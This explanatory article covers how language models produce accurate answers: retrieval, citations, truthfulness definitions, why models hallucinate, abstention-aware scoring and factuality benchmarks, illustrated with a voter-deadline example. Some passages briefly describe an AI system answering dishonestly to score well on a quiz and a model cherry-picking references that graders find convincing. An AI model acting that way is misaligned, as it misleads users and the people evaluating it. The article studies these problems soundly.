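# How language models can give people reliable and safe answers: factual accuracy, retrieval, citation and presentation

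## What a trustworthy answer is and how a language model produces one

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people increasingly ask them questions they used to type into a search engine. The answers are fluent whether or not they are true. Researchers in natural language processing (how computers handle human language), information retrieval (how search works) and AI safety have worked for several years on making these answers accurate and letting readers check them.

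### Where a model's knowledge comes from

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. During this pretraining, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called parameters, so that it better predicts what comes next in the text. Nobody enters facts one by one, but the model can't reliably predict what follows "the capital of Peru is" unless its parameters somehow encode that the capital is Lima. Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can state from its parameters, without looking anything up.

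The knowledge stored in a model's parameters goes out of date. In 2025, Virginia shortened the period that voter registration records are closed before a general election from 21 days to 10, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *2025 Changes to Virginia Election Laws*. A model whose training text mostly predates the change will tend to give the old figure.

One remedy is to fetch documents when the question arrives. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and the name is usually shortened to RAG. Software searches a collection for passages related to the question, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its input. Their collection was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages. To test whether new documents alone could update the answers, they asked the system who held each of 82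 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly but only 4% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2018 copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly, without any retraining.

Searching also requires storage and computing time. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a way to train retrieved information into an extra block of parameters, so that the model can reuse it without another search. This suits stable facts, but not facts that change, such as election deadlines.

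A pretrained model continues text; it does not yet answer questions well. Developers teach it to do so in post-training, using examples of good answers and people's judgments of the model's own attempts. An early and well-documented case is WebGPT, a system from the company OpenAI. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser with a few commands: send a search query, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage. GPT-3 had never seen these commands, so the team recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser and trained the model to imitate them. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person chose the better of two answers, and used most of them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choice. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, scaled so that

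$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher therefore has a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, people preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the forum's highest-voted answers 69% of the time. A model trained only to imitate the demonstrators would not normally be preferred to them more than 50% of the time, so the comparisons seem to have helped.

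### Factuality, grounding and related terms

Suppose that on 14 October 2026 someone asks a chatbot, "Can I still register to vote by post?" The US general election is on 3 November. The person lives in Utah but doesn't say so.

For Utah, the right answer is yes. The Utah Lieutenant Governor's Office's *2026 Utah Election Calendar* (2026) gives the deadline as 5 pm on 23 October. But *NVRA instructions Utah English* (2025), a page from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, which maintains the national registration form, requires a postmark 30 days before the election, which would be 4 October. That page's text dates from 2019. The commission's *Utah Voter Info* (2026) has the current rule, 11 days before the election.

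Factuality is whether a statement is true, and grounding is whether the documents given to the model support it. If the model is given the 2019 text and answers "No, the deadline was 4 October", the answer is grounded but false. If it instead answers "Yes, until 23 October" from parametric knowledge, the answer is true but ungrounded. Lewis and colleagues found that when no retrieved passage contained the answer, their system was still right 11.8% of the time on one set of questions. A reader is better off with a true, ungrounded answer than with a false one, but can't tell it from a lucky guess.

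Some definitions don't clearly separate the two ideas. Lewis and colleagues asked human evaluators to judge factuality, which they defined as whether trusted external sources could corroborate a statement. The 4 October answer would pass this test if the evaluator trusted the federal page.

Attribution means citing a source as support for a statement. The source may not support the statement, even if the statement is true. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a registration deadline that no state has ever used.

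Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. If a model gives a hundred deadlines, each with a stated confidence of 90%, about ninety should be correct. Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". It prevents errors but gives the reader less information. TruthfulQA tests models on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. With one set of instructions, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, which the test counts as truthful but uninformative. WebGPT almost always attempted an answer; 75% of its answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative.

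### Truthfulness and honesty

A false answer can come from a system that has the facts wrong or from one that has them right and misreports them. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate these with three definitions, where $S$ is any statement:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Truthful:} \quad & \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)) \\
\text{Honest:} \quad & \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)) \\
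\text{Undeluded:} \quad & \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))
\end{aligned}$$

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness. Evans, in a call for research on the subject, gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat. It is honest but not truthful if it says so, and truthful but dishonest if it says "round" to score better on a science quiz. A system that never says anything meets all three definitions, so any useful standard must also reward answering.

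Evans and colleagues would set public standards for truthfulness (saying what is true) rather than honesty (saying what one believes). It is unclear what it means for a language model to believe something, whereas an outsider can check a stated legal deadline against the law. They also argue that if training rewards a false statement and separately rewards honesty, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. But a truthfulness standard requires somebody to decide what is true, and they concede that political interests could gain control of whoever does.

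No system is always right, so they propose a standard of avoiding negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Whether it could have done so depends heavily on the information available to it, as the Utah case shows. Answering "4 October" is somewhat excusable for a model with no search tool and only the 2019 text. It is much less excusable for a model that could search, because the same agency had published the right rule nine months earlier.

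Some bad answers also meet the narrow definition. "Registration by post is open in Utah until 23 October" is true but may mislead a reader in West Virginia who takes it as an answer to the question. Evans and colleagues call a system "broadly truthful" if it also avoids misleading people with true statements, is clear, and is well calibrated. They want AI to be broadly truthful but think the idea is too vague to enforce.

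### The voter's question, step by step

The question has no single answer. The national mail form works in 46 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Commission's *National Mail Voter Registration Form FAQs* (2024), and each state sets its own deadline. The table lists Utah's rule with four others from the Commission's *NVRA instructions* (2025) for individual states.

| State | Rule for the mailed form | Position on 14 October 2026 |
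|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 21 days before the election | Closed the day before |
| Virginia | Postmarked 11 days before | Open until 23 October |
| Utah | Received 11 days before | Open until 23 October |
| Washington | Received 8 days before | Open until 26 October |
| Wisconsin | Accepted only as a request for the state's own form or a referral to its website | This form does not register anyone |

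A librarian would ask which state the person lives in. A chatbot can ask too, or it can assume one without saying so. Nakano and colleagues noticed that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question. Guessing the state from the person's location helps only sometimes, because students can live away from home. The Utah Lieutenant Governor's Office's *Learn how to register to vote* explains that such a student may register at either address.

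The model then searches, and a query that doesn't name a state returns whichever states' pages rank highest. Even with "Utah" in the query, the search engine may return an old copy of a page. One version of Utah's own registration page lists only the 12 June deadline for the June primary. A model that retrieves that version in October would be relying on an official page for a deadline that has already passed.

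Then the system has to choose a page. The outdated federal page has the date "December 23, 2025" near the top and a line lower down showing that its text dates from 2019. A filter that accepts recent pages from government sites would accept it. The old text was still on the agency's site in October 2026, in the same list as Virginia instructions that the agency had revised that June.

A model can still write a false sentence when it has a good source to work from. The Federal Voting Assistance Program's *Utah* page, meant for military and overseas voters, lists registrations as "received by" 23 October and mailed ballots as "postmarked by" 2 November. A model summarizing those lines could easily write "your registration must be postmarked by 23 October", which is false and not supported by the page. WebGPT's remaining false statements were typically errors of this kind, made when paraphrasing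 or combining sources, and were rarely wild fabrications.

That sentence's link would lead to a real government page that contains the date 23 October. A reader who checked the page only for the date would be reassured about the claim, even though the page contradicts it.

An answer's wording matters separately from the evidence behind it. "You have until 23 October" and "If you live in Utah, your county clerk must have the form by 5 pm on 23 October" rest on the same evidence, but only the second lets a reader in West Virginia see that it may not apply to them. The model could have nearly conclusive evidence for Utah's date and no information about where the person lives, and a single statement of confidence would hide that difference.

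Finally, the reader acts on the answer. Someone who reads "No, the deadline has passed" may give up, although people in Utah who miss it can still register with two pieces of identification at an early voting site, or at the polls on 3 November, according to the Utah Lieutenant Governor's Office. Someone who reads "postmarked by 23 October" may post the form that afternoon, and it will arrive late. Even where a postmark does count, the voter-information group VoteAmerica warns that it can be dated later than the day of posting, and recommends mailing at least a week ahead. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its citations also made it look more authoritative, and Nakano and colleagues worried that people might therefore check it less.

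### Why safety researchers wanted citations

WebGPT's citations first helped the people who graded its answers during training. A model trained on such grades learns to produce whatever the graders approve of, so if they cannot tell a true answer from a persuasive false one, training rewards both. Checking an arbitrary claim may take an expert an afternoon, but checking whether a quoted passage supports it takes much less time and expertise. Nakano and colleagues therefore required references, and expected graders to agree with each other more often as a result.

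The longer-term argument concerns models that know more than their graders. Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's developers, said in an interview for Patrick's *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, "I think most of the benefit of WebGPT is practice." The hope is that researchers who learn to check today's models, while people can still catch the mistakes, will be better able to oversee stronger ones.

Whether the practice carries over is uncertain. Nakano and colleagues note that their method gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick references that graders will find convincing, even when the evidence as a whole supports a different conclusion. They expect this problem to get worse with more capable models and more contested questions. They suggest training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, so that graders see evidence that a single answer would leave out.

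### One answer or many sources

Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, object to proposals, mainly from Google, to replace the list of search results with a conversational model. They argue that people search to explore, learn and compare, and often do not know at the start what they need to ask. A list of results supports this because it puts different sources side by side. A single synthesized answer hides the range of sources, and its tone suggests that the question is settled.

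Their main example closely resembles the voter's. A person asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse without knowing that the right number depends on their insurance plan. According to the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), this happened to a friend of Bender's, who waited on hold for a nurse who could not help. A page of links would have shown the names of several health plans, and the friend might have noticed that they differed.

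Part of Shah and Bender's argument is out of date. They thought a dialogue system would need "science-fiction level advances" to stand in for a human specialist here, but chatbots now routinely ask for a missing detail. Their point about hidden alternatives does not depend on that forecast. They also accept that a conversational system can work well for someone who knows exactly which fact they want.

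Defenders of conversational answers can reply that citations and follow-up questions restore some of what the list provided. Nakano and colleagues note that users can follow WebGPT's references and judge for themselves. Evans and colleagues add that a conversation, unlike an article, lets the reader challenge a doubtful claim, for example by asking whether a trusted third party would call it misleading.

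The reply is correct but incomplete, because both remedies depend on the reader suspecting a problem. A citation leads to the page the system chose, not to the ones it left out. A follow-up question helps only a person who thinks to ask it, and the Utah voter, like Bender's friend, does not know there is anything to ask. The system has to raise the matter itself for that person, by asking "Which state do you live in?" or by showing that the deadline differs between states.

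## Why language models state falsehoods

Some false answers come from false or outdated training text. But Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model would state falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from were true. They think the falsehoods originate in pretraining and persist because of how developers grade models. They revised the argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

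### Writing true text and recognising it

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the birthday of its first author, Adam Kalai, as an example. DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give the date only if it knew it, and on three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, whereas spelling follows patterns that models like this can learn from examples, so they rarely misspell words.

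Kalai and colleagues compare writing text with a simpler task, judging whether a given text is valid. Any language model can be used for this task by counting a text as valid if the model assigns it a high enough probability. A model that almost never wrote errors would therefore also be good at telling valid texts from invalid ones. When the two can't be told apart reliably, as with birthdays missing from the training text, the model must write errors.

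The formal version starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The training text follows a probability distribution $p$ that contains no errors. The pretrained model has its own distribution $\hat{p}$, and $\text{err}$ is the total probability it gives to errors, which is the chance that a text it writes is wrong. The judge faces a test in which half the texts come from $p$ and half are errors picked at random. It accepts a text $x$ if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of the test it gets wrong. Then

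$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts. The last term is $\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of texts that the judge accepts. It measures how far the model and the training distribution disagree about the total probability of those texts.

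The factor of 2 comes from the judge's mistakes. Each false text makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but if the judge accepts it, the model writes it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice as much. If the judge rejects some valid texts, the model gives the rejected texts the same total probability as the training distribution does, apart from the difference $\delta$. Little of that probability can go to valid texts, since there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them with at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ each. The rest must go to errors.

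The bound can be nearly exact, as in the case of a single birthday. A model with no information gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364 and the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The judge is therefore wrong on half the test, and $\delta$ is zero because the judge accepts nothing. The bound is $2 \times \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{364}$, or 99.73%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

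A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the model puts all its probability on a phrase that is rare in ordinary text, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bound doesn't rule out an error rate of zero. Pretraining tends to shrink $\delta$, because if the accepted texts had too much or too little total probability, scaling it up or down would improve the model's predictions. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, which concerns the model's internal probabilities and not the confidence it states to a user. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this, since its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The theorem therefore limits pretrained models, also called base models. Later training can lower the error rate below the bound by making the model imitate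 its training text less accurately.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can measure $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the whole internet. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues replace it with the singleton rate $\text{sr}$, the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, and for that case the exact statement, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

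$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the two middle terms take off about half a percentage point each. That leaves 19%, minus $\delta$.

The model could memorise all the once-seen birthdays. They matter because they indicate how many facts the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the entries in a pile of birth records concern people who appear only once, the chance that the next record concerns somebody new is also about a fifth. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describes a model that memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, the model says "I don't know" exactly as often as that answer appears in the underlying text, and otherwise picks an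 answer at random. Its error rate almost equals the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on facts about films. They used bigram models, very simple language models that choose each item based only on the previous one, and trained each on 10,000 entries listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They varied how often facts repeated to move the once-seen share from 0% to 100%. As it increased, the rate of false entries rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This slope is half what the birthday example suggests, but it is consistent with the theorem because the bound subtracts the models' miscalibration, which also rose.

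They then deliberately made the calibration worse by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. False statements fell by up to 40% without a loss of accuracy, and the drop was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. This is good evidence that making a model less calibrated can reduce its errors, though the experiments trained models on small, controlled sets of facts and did not train a full chatbot.

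Rarity doesn't explain every error. Models seldom get a country's capital wrong, as the theory predicts, because capitals appear often. But the titles of published papers also tend to appear in several places, and models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Other errors come from how a model represents text. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word in pieces such as "D" and "EEP", not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model, correctly counts one by spelling the word out before answering, which fixes an error that more training text might not have.

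### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training teaches a model to say "I don't know" at least some of the time, but most tests then give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale and might give that reply 3 or 4, less than the 5 or 6 it gives a fair answer with factual errors.

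Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test came from declining questions rather than from weaker factual knowledge.

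Simple arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under this scoring. The claim that this explains the behaviour of today's chatbots is an inference about how companies choose between models and training methods, and the paper doesn't document such a choice. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on this test is some evidence against the inference. People who rate answers also tend to prefer ones that agree with them, as Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) note in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, so training on their ratings can reward agreement over truth.

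### Making wrong answers cost something

The proposed remedy is to take points off for errors. Pick a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. An answer that has probability $c$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$c - (1 - c)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $c > t$. At $t = 0.75$ an error costs 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2). A model that is 60% sure can expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so it should abstain. At 80% it can expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, so it should answer. Offering a fraction $t$ of a point for abstaining, and nothing for an error, creates the same incentive.

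Penalties for wrong answers are old, and some exams for people use them. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark for language models, also subtracts points for errors. Kalai and colleagues add an "open rubric", which means that the question itself states the scoring rule. Without that rule, nothing in the question indicates whether the model should answer as it would in an exam or as it would when advising someone on a safety limit. If each question states its threshold, the best policy is always to answer only when the chance of being right is above that threshold. Kalai and colleagues also want the rule added to the main benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate test for hallucinations.

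Their experiment tested whether a method that reduces errors would look good or bad under each kind of scoring. They ran SimpleQA in February 2026 on four leading models of the time. The method was a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each pair in the table shows the average score without and then with the check.

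| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Errors cost 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Errors cost 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

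The check lowered all four models' scores on ordinary accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check helped in every case. Two details weaken this result slightly. The check also improved scores when errors lost a point but the question didn't mention the penalty, so the penalty alone reverses the incentive. And when the stated rule was plain accuracy, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers and never abstain, so the small gains under that rule come from a different procedure.

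Stating the penalty changed how the models behaved. Without the check, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it was told that each error would lose a point, but all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but still far too little, and would have scored higher by not answering at all.

Smaller models hardly respond to the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding one line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Models misjudging their own knowledge doesn't fully explain this,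 because the threshold still made almost no difference when Moon told them the probability that an answer was right and asked whether to give it.

An open rubric is thus a good way to score models, but writing the rule into a prompt won't make a model follow it. Developers would have to train for that, for instance with rewards that depend on a model's confidence. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary users don't state a threshold, so a chatbot also has to estimate how much a mistake would matter. Someone who asks about a voter registration deadline, for example, is unlikely to specify a penalty for a wrong date.

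### Whether false answers are inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be right about everything, which would mean that better incentives can't solve the problem completely. Their proof uses diagonalization, a technique from set theory. They number all possible models 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting each stage of a model's training separately, and number all possible questions the same way. They then imagine a world in which the right answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the right answer to each question also has to differ from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

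Kalai and colleagues reply that a model without hallucinations is easy to build. It could answer using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Both sides are right because they define "hallucination" differently. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output for each question and count any other output as a hallucination, including "I don't know" unless that is the designated answer. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) explicitly makes the same choice and treats silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. The word usually means a plausible falsehood presented as fact, and an honest refusal doesn't fit that definition. The proof rules out only a model that answers every question correctly.

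Some versions of the argument use a real problem instead of an invented world. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for all programs, so a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs, though a model could instead decline to answer the hard cases.

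These proofs also don't show how often people will meet the errors. Infinitely many questions can together have a tiny probability of being asked. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which every model gets infinitely many questions wrong against the same fixed set of right answers, though its title describes the practical problem as solvable. For questions about a birthday or a deadline, the singleton rate is a far more relevant limit than diagonalization.

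Abstaining can also reduce the number of correct answers a model gives. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, on a trade-off between validity and breadth. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. The database with a calculator is an extreme example of the second outcome, since it is never wrong but can't answer most questions. The consistency check on SimpleQA was a milder case. It lowered Grok 4's accuracy by 13 points because the model withheld many answers that would have been right.

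### How a model can tell what it knows

To abstain without withholding answers it could get right, a model needs some internal sign of which questions it can answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports finding one. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many signals, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only when the model read the name of a person or thing it could recall facts about, and others almost only for names it didn't know. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model more likely to invent details about a made-up athlete, and the researchers could also adjust features to make it refuse questions about people it knew.

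Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, has a similar mechanism. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continues with "Pickleball", the kind of guess that pretraining encourages. When answering a user as a chatbot, it replies that it can't find a record of this person. Features that promote a "can't answer" reply appear to be active by default in conversations, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. Artificially activating the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport.

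The mechanism can also fail without any tampering. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined to answer. In the Karpathy case, several "known" features were weakly active and holding back the "can't answer" features. Suppressing the "known" features strongly enough made the model decline.

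This explanation is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. But it suggests why models make things up about subjects they have partly learned. The signal can respond to a familiar name even when the model hasn't learned the particular fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a comparable example: a small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know", while one that has learned a little has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer. The registration deadline is harder for the same reason, since any large model's training data will include the name "Utah" many times, whether or not it includes the current rule.

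## How factual accuracy is measured

Researchers can measure how much a model knows, and how often it guesses, by asking it short questions whose answers they already have. Long answers need another method, because nobody can list in advance every true sentence a model might write. In other tests, researchers give the model a document and check only whether its answer agrees with the document.

### Short questions answered from memory

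*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, the question set behind several figures in the previous section. One person wrote each question to have a single, unchanging answer, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and a second person answered it independently. The team kept the question only if the two answers matched and at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models was wrong. A ChatGPT model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, the correct answer to a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names him but tentatively adds Virgil van Dijk counts as incorrect.

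In 2024, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined the rest. Wei and colleagues summarised each model's results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of its share of right answers among all questions and its share among the questions it attempted. For a model that attempts $A$ of $N$ questions and gets $c$ right, this comes to

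$$F = \frac{2c}{N + A}$$

GPT-4o scored 38.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35.0%, even though GPT-4o gave far more wrong answers. Under this formula, one more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above $F/2$, which for GPT-4o was only 19%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers instead.

SimpleQA is now too easy for a model that can search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 with web search gets 95.1% of the questions right, and some of the remaining questions are faulty. The test is harder for a model answering from memory. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1% right on *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaner set of 1,000 questions that Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut down from the original.

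AA-Omniscience has more specialised questions and does deduct points for errors. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A program built on a language model wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in six fields, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The program also revised or discarded ambiguous questions. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The models being tested have no search tool and are told that not answering is better than answering wrongly.

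Another model sorts the replies into four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that admits to not knowing counts as an abstention. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of replies with each grade, in that order, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{accuracy} &= \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \\[4pt]
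\text{net score} &= 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \\[4pt]
\text{hallucination rate} &= \frac{i}{p+i+a}
\end{aligned}$$

The net score applies the penalty rule from the previous section, subtracting one point for each error. The hallucination rate is the share of errors among all responses other than correct answers.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped the questions that had become too easy. In the resulting table, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which is its accuracy minus the 12% of questions it answered wrong. It failed to get 21% of the questions right, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. The published figures are rounded, so the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, about 4%.

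Out of 100 questions, Fable answers about 79 correctly and 12 incorrectly, so roughly 13% of the answers it gives are wrong, not more than half. A model that answered 20 questions correctly and 3 incorrectly, and declined the other 77, would have a hallucination rate of only 3/80, about 4%, because it declined most of the test. Yet 3 of its 23 answers would be wrong, which is also 13%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the table, 8%. Models of that size store few specialist facts, so it almost certainly achieves this rate by abstaining. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% rate shows that it rarely guesses, but its usefulness also depends on how many questions it can answer.

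A model that abstained on every question would get a net score of zero. In November 2025 that would have ranked fourth, because only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The top score has since risen to 67 on a harder set of questions.

How often a model abstains depends partly on the wording of the test. When the research group Epoch AI asked models the cleaned-up SimpleQA questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding a line that calls the test a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The added line makes sense for measuring how much a model knows, but the results no longer show whether the model can tell when it doesn't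 know. These percentages also can't be used to estimate how often everyday answers are wrong, because the test makers chose questions that models tend to fail.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of statements, some true and some false. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on biographies, breaks a text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The sentence "Utah voters can register by post until 23 October or at the polls on election day" contains two such claims. A model extracts the claims and checks each one against a reference source, and the score is the share of claims that the source supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind this method: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source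 doesn't contradict itself.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024 and uses Google instead of a fixed source. A model rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name, and discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. It then writes a search query, reads the result snippets, and writes another query based on them. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

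The share of supported claims, called precision, is easy to inflate. A model could repeat one correct fact over and over, as *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) points out, or write one safe sentence and stop. The developers of SAFE therefore combined precision with a measure of how much the answer contains. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, give the definition. If $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims have support, and $K$ is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain, then

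$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

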